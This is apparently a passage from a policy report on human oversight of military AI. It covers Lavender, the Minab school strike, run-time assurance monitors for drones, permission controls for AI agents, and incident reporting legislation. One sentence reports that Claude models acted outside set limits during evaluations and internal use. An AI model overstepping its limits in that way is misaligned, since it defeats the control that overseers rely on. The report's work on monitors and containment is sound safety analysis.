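Ben Green, a scholar of government technology, concluded from earlier evidence of this kind that many oversight rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, published in a law journal in 2022), he examined 41 policies, mostly for civilian uses such as courts and welfare offices. He argues that the vast majority of research shows people cannot provide the protection these policies call for. He also argues that officials who believe a human will catch the errors feel safe adopting software they would otherwise have rejected. When the software fails, the person who approved its output gets the blame, and the vendor and the officials who chose it are held less accountable.

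The argument also applies to targeting. A defense ministry could buy a classifier that fails its tests in cities and field it anyway by making its use "subject to human approval". If an officer with 40 seconds to decide then approves a strike on a bakery, investigators could blame the officer who signed the form instead of the ministry that fielded the classifier.

Some argue that human review can work if the task is designed better. People improved on the AI at identifying birds because they knew birds. West Point cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made some participants make their own decision, wait, or request the AI's suggestion before they could see it. Those participants adopted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion with an explanation, but the designs that helped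 most were the ones they liked least.

This evidence shows that people can sometimes check machines, and Green's proposal does not assume otherwise. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review. Requiring evidence would suit a defense ministry well, since it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on human approval. Public review is harder because an enemy could use published figures on which errors slip through, so inspectors general or legislative committees would have to read them in private.

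### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried approval in war concerns Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man. They said the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists after finding the program right about 90 percent of the time in a sample of several hundred names.

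The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, that the program is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal definitions.

Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. They consider the account of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, and think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. They say this in a footnote and describe the controversy as beyond the scope of their paper, so their view does not settle the matter. Both accounts could also be true, for different officers or in different weeks. Without the military's records of each review, outsiders cannot tell how common either practice was.

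A 10 percent error rate across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. If the officers' account is accurate, spending twenty minutes on each check instead would have helped little, because reviewers were checking that the target was a man. That check can catch a woman marked by mistake, but it cannot reveal that a man is a civil defense worker with a militant's old phone. If commanders had decided to tolerate the remaining errors, as Kahn and colleagues' explanation implies, catching them was not the reviewers' job.

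### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and plan strikes. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it in the war against Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in one program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

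Those totals do not show how long anyone spent on a target, because planners can prepare a target long before a war. A building in Minab, in southern Iran, had been in the target files for years. On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school there. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Other counts run from about 165 to more than 175.

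The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images analyzed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reported. The school had its own website, but US intelligence still listed the building as a military site.

Several checks could have corrected this, and reporters' sources describe failures in at least three.

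- An analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, but nobody saw the note. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, says investigators named the missed note and systems that did not communicate with each other as the two central failures.
- When targeting data is old, intelligence officers are expected to verify it against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint from The New York Times. Semafor could not establish whether anyone had asked for a detailed comparison of old and new images.
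- The Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.

AI's role in the Minab strike is still unknown. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude, the language model used with Maven, does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that, in his opinion,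 a human had made the final decision.

The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates the article's own summary, in which an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven all contributed. Even if Bloomberg is right about the recommendation, software that passes on an entry from an old database has repeated a human mistake. Misreading recent images and ranking the building highly as a result would be a different failure, but no public evidence shows that Maven did this.

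For the same reason, a widely repeated accuracy figure is weak evidence about Minab. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a Spanish repost of a Military Times article, reports that Maven identifies objects with about 60 percent accuracy and human analysts with 84 percent. Bloomberg published the same numbers in early 2024, so they describe a version of Maven at least two years older than the one used in the war. They also measure object recognition, but the US military's difficulty was knowing what people were using the building for.

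The official investigation has produced no public answer. The military opened a formal inquiry in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault for the school strike (Michigan Public, 2026). That month, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school. US Central Command declined to discuss AI while the inquiry was open (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon had not released them by November 26.

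Based on what is known so far, people approved the strike without catching an error that a recent photograph or a web search might have revealed. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Even an attentive reviewer with plenty of time could have made the same mistake from the same file.

### What would make approval a real check

A reviewer needs information that does not come from the machine or its sources. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 70 percent of errors. If they work from different evidence and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91 percent. If both read the same file, the second may add nothing, and if the file is wrong, both may miss the error. When software labels a building, a rule could require a reviewer who has not seen the label to check an image from the past 30 days and search public sources.

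Software should enforce such a rule, not just warn officers when they break it. If the accounts given to CNN are accurate, officers at Minab could proceed despite the alerts. Software can block a target from going forward until somebody attaches the new image, and can require a named senior officer to sign any exception. Exceptions will sometimes be justified, such as when a missile launcher is about to fire, but not for a school building that has stood in the same place for years.

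The time available to check each target depends partly on staffing. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 63 eight-hour shifts. A military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can find 63 trained people to check them beforehand, especially if it prepared most of the list before the war. But civilian-harm staff were reportedly cut.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse without suffering for it, which campaigners for meaningful human control already demand. The refusal rate is a poor measure of whether they have this authority, since a unit that approves 99.8 percent of proposals may have excellent software or officers who are afraid to refuse.

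A service can learn whether its reviewers catch machine errors only by measuring error rates. It could test reviewers with planted errors, as it would supervisors, and should also count how many good targets they reject. The planted errors should include an outdated file, a decoy and a confident wrong label, because a reviewer may be good at catching one kind and miss another. With 200 planted errors, the service would know the overall catch rate to within about 7 percentage points. It should also run the same cases with the software alone and with analysts alone to learn whether the combination is better than either.

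Exercises leave out fear, fatigue and pressure from superiors, so the service would need wartime records too. For every proposed target, these records would show where the proposal came from, what material the reviewer opened and for how long, what the reviewer decided, and what investigators later found at the site. A second team could re-examine a random sample of approved and refused targets without knowing the first decision. No military appears to have published such figures.

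The unreleased Minab inquiry may already contain the most useful facts. If a reviewer saw the alert about old intelligence and dismissed it, a lock would have helped. If the alert never reached the person who approved the strike, the Pentagon needs to connect its databases first. If Maven raised the building's priority because of the old entry, its engineers need to make it give less weight to older records.

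## Can limits on autonomous functions be written down and enforced?

Reviewers miss errors and supervisors run out of time, so a lot depends on limits that a machine's software cannot override. Supervision, the Pentagon's flexible standard and the ICRC's proposed treaty rules all rely on a drone staying within the limits its commander has set.

### Kinds of limit

An operating limit is only as reliable as the method used to check it while the system runs. The examples below use the invented coastal drone and air base.

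| Limit | Example | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay inside a 10-kilometer square | Position and speed |
| Time | Stop attacking after 40 minutes | A clock |
| Number of actions | Fire twice, then ask again | A counter |
| Permitted tools and data | Read radar tracks but never edit the list of protected sites | Access controls outside the AI |
| Confidence threshold | Report "unknown" below 90 percent | The classifier's estimate of its own reliability |
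| Target type | Attack patrol boats only | The classifier being right |

The first four checks don't depend on the AI's judgment. A cap of two shots is crude, but it still works if the classifier misidentifies every vessel. If the drone mistakes trawlers for patrol boats, the cap limits the loss to two trawlers.

Each limit also has to cover the right thing. An area limit on the drone does not confine its missile, which may fly several kilometers past the edge, so the rule also has to limit where the target may be. A time limit shortens the period in which the drone can do harm but does not make harm less likely in any given minute. FOCA, the Swiss civil aviation regulator, makes a related point about collision risk in *How to apply for an operational authorization based on SORA*, its guide for drone operators. The guide lists limits on area and time of day among the most common restrictions,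 but warns that limits on total flight time can be harder to justify.

The Defense Department already limits the data that staff can share with some AI services. Harper reported that the Pentagon's September instruction on AI-assisted coding bars staff from entering non-public code or schematics into outside AI services that the department has not approved.

### How run-time assurance works

The main engineering method for enforcing a limit is run-time assurance, in which a simple, well-tested monitor watches a complex controller and overrides it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The jet's Automatic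 Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The same sequence can restrain a pilot or a neural network:

1. The main controller proposes a command, such as "continue north".
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and heading, and calculates whether a safe escape would still be available.
3. If it would, the command passes through unchanged.
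4. If it would not, a fallback controller takes over and flies a maneuver that engineers have tested beforehand.
5. The main controller gets control back when a set condition is met.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

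The last step, returning control, needs a policy decision. Some systems return control as soon as the danger has passed, and others wait for a further condition, such as a person's approval. Waiting for a person is safer for an armed drone that has just tried to leave its area, because the attempt suggests something is wrong with the software. If the link is down, the drone should fly home.

This design is attractive mainly because the monitor does not depend on how the controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying safety gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification each time they change the controller. That would help reviewers who cannot keep up with constant updates to military AI. They could examine the monitor thoroughly once, then focus on changes to the monitor, the aircraft or the limits. Hobbs and colleagues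 add that the method should increase confidence in a controller that people already have some reason to trust, and should not replace that trust.

### A boundary with room to turn

For a geographic limit, the drone must switch to its fallback when the distance left to the boundary is no greater than the distance it might cover before it has stopped or turned away:

d ≤ e + vt + s

Here d is the measured distance to the boundary, e the possible position error, v the speed, t the reaction time and s the distance needed to stop or turn. FOCA works through two cases, allowing one second to react and 7 meters for positioning and mapping errors. The last row of the table applies the same formula to a faster aircraft.

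| Drone | Speed | Error | Reaction | Stop or turn | Buffer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multicopter that stops | 10 m/s | 7 m | 10 m | 5 m | 22 m |
| Fixed-wing that turns | 30 m/s | 7 m | 30 m | 159 m | 196 m |
| Fixed-wing that turns | 60 m/s | 7 m | 60 m | 636 m | 703 m |

Doubling the speed more than triples the buffer, because the radius of a turn grows with the square of the speed. The coastal drone can use 92 percent of its 10-kilometer square at 30 meters per second and 74 percent at 60.

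The formula's result is only as accurate as its inputs. A wind of 10 meters per second blowing toward the boundary would carry the slower fixed-wing drone roughly 100 meters farther while it reacts and turns, which would put it over the boundary. Jamming can cause a larger error. If the drone loses satellite navigation and its position error grows by 10 meters a minute, it needs a buffer of almost 600 meters after 40 minutes, so the monitor has to shrink the permitted area as the flight goes on. An enemy who transmits false navigation signals can in effect move the boundary without changing the software.

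The monitor therefore has to check its own inputs. The F-16 system does not activate if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because bad navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. That rule is sensible with a conscious pilot aboard, but an unmanned drone whose monitor has failed needs a different one, such as disarming its weapon and heading home on a compass course.

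### What flight tests have found

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of such limits, conducted at Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2024. The researchers installed a monitor on the X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments, and ran 14 test scenarios over five flights. The limits were a geographic boundary, an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet and a load range of 0.2 to 4 g. The pilot had orders to try to break them.

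The system blends the pilot's command with the fallback controller's, giving the fallback more weight as the aircraft nears a limit, instead of switching abruptly between them. In one run, the pilot pushed toward the boundary for about 25 seconds while the jet flew along it. The aircraft stayed within the boundary and both altitude limits in every test.

The measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the software capped the load it commanded and used a simplified model of how the aircraft would respond. Some flights also involved rapid losses of speed, which the monitor did not prevent because none of its limits covered them. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow.

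Fourteen successes are also a small sample. If the trials were independent, they give 95 percent confidence only that the system works at least 81 percent of the time. Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that is turning the method into a product, so it would be valuable for an outside group to repeat the test. A human was at the controls, although the system is meant to supervise AI pilots as well.

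Other flights of the same jet did put AI in control. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the X-62A's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, date from the 1990s and stayed unchanged when engineers added machine learning. Edwards Air Force Base reports that teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The flights ended with dogfights against crewed F-16s in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. This is good evidence that limits can stay fixed while the software they constrain changes quickly, though the limits were not the only protection because a safety pilot was also aboard.

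NASA has tested the idea on civil drones. Ancel (2024) describes flights in which onboard software detected and assessed hazards, then commanded the aircraft to maneuver.

All of these tests concern how an aircraft flies. They support strong confidence in limits on position and altitude, but provide no evidence about whether software can keep to a limit on whom or what it attacks.

### Limits that need interpretation

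A monitor can enforce a limit only on something it can measure, such as distance to a boundary or time. No sensor measures hostile intent. To enforce "Do not fire if civilians are present," the monitor would need a second classifier to recognize civilians. That classifier would be about as complex as the software it was checking, and if engineers trained both on similar pictures, both might fail to recognize the same civilians, such as the crew of a fishing boat.

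Classifiers become less accurate when conditions differ from those in their training data, often without any drop in reported confidence. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that Maven was about 60 percent accurate, but only around 30 percent accurate in snow. In 2021 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published a set of tests for this problem, including one on identifying buildings and land use in satellite images. Accuracy on that test fell from about 60 percent on images from the training period to 53 percent on later ones, and to 32 percent on later images from Africa, the worst region. Models trained on more varied images have since handled such changes better, but the few public figures for military classifiers are old.

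A confidence threshold is weak protection against this, as the ambulance drone showed, and raising the threshold may not help. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network assigns nearly 100% confidence to its answers when inputs are far enough from its training data.

Policy writers can often replace a limit that needs interpretation with one a machine can measure. For the coastal drone, "no civilians present" might become "fire only inside the zone that the navy has closed to shipping, only within two hours of the last patrol, and never within 500 meters of a second vessel". A machine can check most of these conditions with radar, a clock and a map.

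But somebody first has to judge whether the substitute is close enough. If small wooden boats don't show up on the radar, the 500-meter rule won't protect them. If fishermen ignore the closure, the patrol's report may be out of date after 20 minutes. Planners have to know the local waters to choose the rule, a supervisor has to notice when it no longer fits, and an operator has to handle the cases it doesn't settle. Writing interpretive limits as numbers therefore moves some of the human work to planning and leaves the rest in the mission.

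The rule also has to specify which mistake is worse. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16 system with an elevator door. The F-16 system's designers kept false alarms very rare because a single false pull-up might lead pilots to turn it off. An elevator door should reopen whenever somebody might be in the way, even if it is often wrong. A limit that protects civilians from a drone hunting patrol boats should tolerate false alarms, as the elevator door does, because the navy can usually find the boat again. For a ship under missile attack, a false alarm can be fatal too, because it could stop the ship from defending itself.

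### AI agents and open-ended lists of actions

A drone can steer, climb, jam and fire, and an engineer can write a limit for each. A general-purpose AI agent has many more functions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint publication by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes agents as having tools to take "a range of discretionary actions" ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). TechInformed notes that some agents also create sub-agents to do part of the work.

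Even a simple agent has too many possible courses of action to list. With ten tools and twenty steps, it could use the tools in 10^20 different sequences, not counting what it writes or sends at each step. Actions that are acceptable separately may also be harmful in combination. An intelligence agency might reasonably let an agent read a secret file or e-mail a contractor, but not e-mail the contractor after reading the file.

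Run-time assurance is also harder to apply here because an agent may have no safe fallback. A drone can hover or fly home, but stopping an agent halfway through a database update may leave the records worse than before, and nobody can recall a message that an ally has already read. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had acted outside set limits during evaluations and internal use.

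The better approach is to list what an agent may do and block everything else. The controls should sit outside the agent, where it cannot change them. For example, an agent that prepares target options could be able to read imagery but unable to write to the approved target list. The controls can also automatically enforce rules about combinations of actions, such as closing an agent's outside connections after it opens a secret file until a person reviews the session. A machine can check these limits because they cover access. They do not cover the quality of the agent's reasoning, so an agent that stays within its permissions can still recommend the wrong building as a target.

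Government guidance is similar but binds very few people. In May, CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, joined the NSA and counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in issuing advice on adopting AI agents. The risks it lists include privilege escalation (an agent gaining more access than it should have), emergent behavior and gaps in accountability. According to PAI Platform's summary, *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), organizations should never give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk tasks. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes the advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

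The October publication by NIST, NSA and CISA sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down and verifying containment before an agent resumes work. The more basic question of how a network should identify an agent and establish what it is authorized to do is still under discussion. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST series, addresses this question.

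Military use has moved faster than this. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies* says defense personnel have deployed more than half a million custom agents. Google, whose software the agents use, sponsored the page. Most of these agents probably do office work, but the Pentagon's Agent Network also supports targeting, which could hardly count as low-risk. Either the department has decided that the May advice doesn't apply to such tools, or it has controls it has not described.

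### Do tight limits remove the benefit of autonomy?

Limits written in advance cover only foreseeable situations, but commanders want autonomous weapons partly to handle unforeseen ones. Drones that return home whenever they meet a situation the limits don't cover will often turn back. Enforcing even a simple boundary restricts how an aircraft can fly. In a 1-kilometer square, the drone flying at 30 meters per second could use only 37 percent of the area. On the X-62A, the monitor began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, and the jet bounced up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit.

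Good design can considerably reduce that drawback. The developers of the F-16 system ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From their timing, the developers decided that the system should step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so the limit hardly restricts a competent pilot.

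Firm limits can also allow more autonomy. The Air Force could let experimental AI fly a jet in a dogfight partly because separate software kept the aircraft within its limits. Without that software, each new version of the AI would have needed far more testing before anyone would fly with it.

The objection is stronger for limits on targets. A drone that may attack only inside a closed zone will miss a patrol boat that leaves the zone and mixes with ferries, and no placement of the limit avoids this. A commander who accepts that loss does so because nobody has shown that the software can tell patrol boats from ferries. The loss should shrink if tests show that it can.

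Pilots can also turn the F-16 system off, which helped them trust it. Turning off a limit on a weapon needs to be more tightly restricted. If any operator can lift a limit during a fight, the limit isn't binding, so the policy should specify which officer may lift it, for which function, and for how long.

### What would justify wider limits

A service should widen one limit at a time, starting where a mistake would do the least damage. At Edwards, the AI flew defensive maneuvers before it flew head-on attacks. The coastal drone might first patrol a larger area unarmed, then mark targets there for an operator. It would fire there by itself only after both stages had gone well.

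For limits a machine can measure, testers should try to make the monitor fail, as the pilot did on the X-62A. They should also add false navigation signals, strong wind, a failed sensor and an AI at the controls, all of which those flights left out. Some runs should start right at the limit, where the fallback has the least room.

Limits on target type need far more evidence. To be 95 percent confident that the drone wrongly attacks fewer than one in 1,000 harmless boats, testers need about 3,000 encounters without a single error, and those encounters have to resemble the new conditions. Tests on 3,000 trawlers in daylight would show little about how the drone handles trawlers at night, and nothing about how it handles a patrol boat whose crew has hung nets over the side.

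Simulation can supply most but not all of those encounters. When AI first flew the X-62A test jet, DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, found no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. Live trials therefore must test the simulator as well as the drone. A navy can gather more evidence on ordinary patrols by having the software record what it would have attacked outside its current limits, while those limits still prevent it from firing. Analysts can then check what each boat it would have attacked turned out to be.

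As with hand-off trials, the pass mark should be set before the test, and an official outside the program should decide whether the drone has met it. Otherwise, program staff under pressure may skip the test. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials said the department's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition, the function where a limit is hardest to check.

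## Do monitoring and reporting change who does what?

A trial that justifies a drone's limits covers one version of the software, one group of crews and one enemy, and all three may have changed within a year. Engineers update the model, experienced operators transfer, and the enemy learns what the camera misses. The officially approved division of tasks can then be wrong even though nobody has broken a rule. The NSCAI called for feedback loops partly for this reason, to return information about performance to people who can change the system, its limits or its human roles. The human roles are probably the hardest to change, because a command can install new software more easily than it can find more operators.

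### The steps of a loop

Suppose a shop in the town near the invented air base starts selling a delivery drone that looks like a hostile one. A complete loop would handle the problem in six steps.

1. Record. The system saves each classification, what the operator saw and did, and the software version. Staff later add what the drone turned out to be.
2. Detect. Each week the performance analyst checks 40 classifications, of which two are normally wrong. Six or more errors trigger a report.
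3. Report. The analyst tells the base commander and a central office that hears from every base with the same software.
4. Decide. A named official has two days to accept the risk, restrict the system or suspend it.
5. Change. Engineers need six weeks to retrain the model. Until then, the software may not jam drones of that shape automatically, even in a declared attack, and the watch operator identifies each one.
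6. Retrain. Operators learn to recognize the new drone and practice the temporary rule. When the new model arrives, the official decides whether identification goes back to the software.

The trigger in step 2 is a compromise. With a normal error rate of 5 percent, a sample of 40 will contain six or more errors by chance about once in 72 weeks. If the true rate triples to 15 percent, the analyst has a 57 percent chance of noticing in any one week and 92 percent within three weeks. A lower trigger would catch the problem sooner but send the commander more false alarms.

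The fifth step changes who does what, and it gives the operator more work. If 20 of the new drones fly past each day and each takes 50 seconds to identify, that adds about 17 minutes a day. This is easy on a quiet day, but if three drones arrived together, the operator would again have too little time. The official therefore has to check the staffing before moving the task.

Feedback loops can break at any step. At Minab, an analyst noticed and recorded that the building had changed, but nobody who could act on the note received it. Tests before the 2003 invasion of Iraq had shown that the Patriot system could mistake aircraft for missiles, but its operators never learned about this problem.

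### Who can suspend a system

An operator needs the power to stop a function at once, and a base commander needs the power to take the system out of use locally. Neither power protects other bases that run the same software, so one official must be able to suspend a version everywhere. That official should not be the program manager, who has a stake in keeping the system in service. Britain's JSP 936 comes close to this with its rule on withdrawing systems that behave outside acceptable bounds.

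Suspending a system can also be dangerous, because the system may be a base's only defense. A policy could let a commander under attack switch it back on for a few hours, provided the commander signs for the decision and reports it.

An agency that has the power to suspend a system's use may not do so. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after automatic flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to switch the software off and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December the agency's analysts estimated that, without the fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

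The FAA had detected the fault and had the authority to act, but it relied on pilots to recover within seconds. The eventual fix changed the software, limited how hard the software could push against the pilot, and added simulator training. An official who leaves a faulty system in service and relies on people to handle its failures is assigning them a role, and should have to show that they can perform it.

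### Evidence from aviation

Civil aviation has the best-documented reporting system. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at TWA.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The FAA had started its own program, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. Pilots, controllers and others have filed more than two million reports. NASA can send alerts but cannot order changes.

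It is harder to show how many lives this has saved. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of US agencies and companies that uses safety data to choose improvements, reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. Newer aircraft and other measures contributed to the decline. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, since it rises when people become more willing to report.

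In one case, incidents changed the division of tasks between people and a machine. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. The same conflict arose over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. One crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

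In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller disagrees. While they do so, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping those aircraft apart. The evidence here favored giving the machine more authority. A policy that treats every added human check as an improvement could not have allowed that change. The change came almost three years after the near miss and only after a disaster, even though aviation has two advantages that a military feedback loop lacks: crashes are public, and every airline wants to prevent them.

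### The incident programs before Congress

Both chambers considered incident reporting for military AI in the 2027 defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft would create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. As described, the repository would only collect the data, and someone else would have to act on it.

The House proposal goes further. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026, would require the defense secretary to name one official to receive reports, look for trends and issue alerts. The official would sort each incident by whether it needs a local, program-level or department-wide response. Only incidents that need a department-wide response would require a written corrective plan, and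 the department would have to confirm that it had carried out the plan before continuing to use the system.

The House text protects service members, civilian staff and contractors from retaliation for good-faith reports, and it counts near misses as incidents. It also requires access to logs and model information. Without that access, an investigator may be unable to tell a software fault from an operator's mistake. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the program as the first of its kind but notes that many details remain vague.

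The text lists remediation, retesting, mitigation and deployment restrictions as possible responses. The secretary could also reassign tasks or retrain operators, but nothing in the text prompts anyone to consider it. The definition of an incident starts from what the AI system does, such as causing unintended harm or operating outside approved limits. Suppose targeting software correctly reports that a file is seven years old, and an officer with 40 seconds to decide approves the strike anyway. Staff might not report the case because the software worked, even though it shows that the officer's task was impossible.

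The department must confirm the corrective plan's mitigation measures, "if any", so a plan with none could meet the requirement. The official works inside the department, whereas pilots report to NASA because it is not their regulator. The draft forbids retaliation but does not guarantee that the names of people who make reports will be kept secret.

Horvitz and colleagues want to protect people who report incidents and also to hold people accountable, but these goals can conflict. The US military has a way to do both after aircraft accidents, which is to run two separate investigations. One promises witnesses confidentiality to learn the cause, and the other gathers evidence that commanders and courts can use. Investigations of AI incidents could follow the same model.

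MeriTalk reported that the bill approved by the full House committee included the reporting program. In a related amendment, listed in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1*, Representative Ro Khanna sought a report on how the Pentagon's AI office could gather input from its workforce during and after deployment. Another gap is that suppliers may learn of a fault from civilian customers before any soldier sees it. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described an October proposal for new reporting requirements on large AI contractors whose models the department uses.

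It is still unclear whether the final bill will contain the House incident program, the Senate incident repository, a mixture of the two or neither. Neither program appears in the headings of the first two titles of the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee released on December 8, but this is weak evidence that they were dropped, because the House had put its version in Title XV, on cyberspace.

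### Cuts to the test office

Someone outside a program also has to look for problems its own staff would rather not find. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to do this for weapons. The office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 civilians and military personnel to 46 and to end its contractor support. The department said a review had found redundant functions. The cut proposed for 2027 would also reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee's framework would give it more work.

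A smaller office might be enough if the armed services took over its work, but the services would then be testing systems they want to field. The negotiated bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The section's heading alone does not show whether Congress restored any staff or money.

### Intelligence and other non-weapon uses

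Feedback is harder to get in intelligence work than at an air base. When software wrongly flags someone as a suspected terrorist, there may be no wreckage to prompt an inquiry, and the person may never learn of the mistake. Agencies therefore have to search for errors, for example by having a second analyst review a sample of flagged and unflagged people.

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), signed on October 24, 2024, set the rules for these uses until June 2026. *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), AGORA's archived copy, warns that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if systems lacked sufficient protections. A companion framework set out the detailed duties. It prohibited some uses, such as issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. It labeled others "high-impact", including classifying a person as a suspected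 terrorist, and required agencies to follow minimum practices for them.

Civilian agencies follow a similar pattern under M-25-21, a memo the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memo defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. It does not apply to national security systems, which are the computer systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons.

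President Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026. The table compares what the three sets of rules require.

| | NSM-25 framework | M-25-21 | NSPM-11, public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Regular testing, and periodic review by people of whether risks or context have changed | Ongoing monitoring for changes in the system, its data or its use | Systems must allow monitoring and correction |
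| Human role | Trained operators, human oversight and clear accountability | Trained operators, human oversight and a fail-safe where practicable | Commanders and agency heads stay accountable |
| Reports from below | A channel for staff to report unsafe or prohibited uses | Feedback from users and the public | Left to a later policy |
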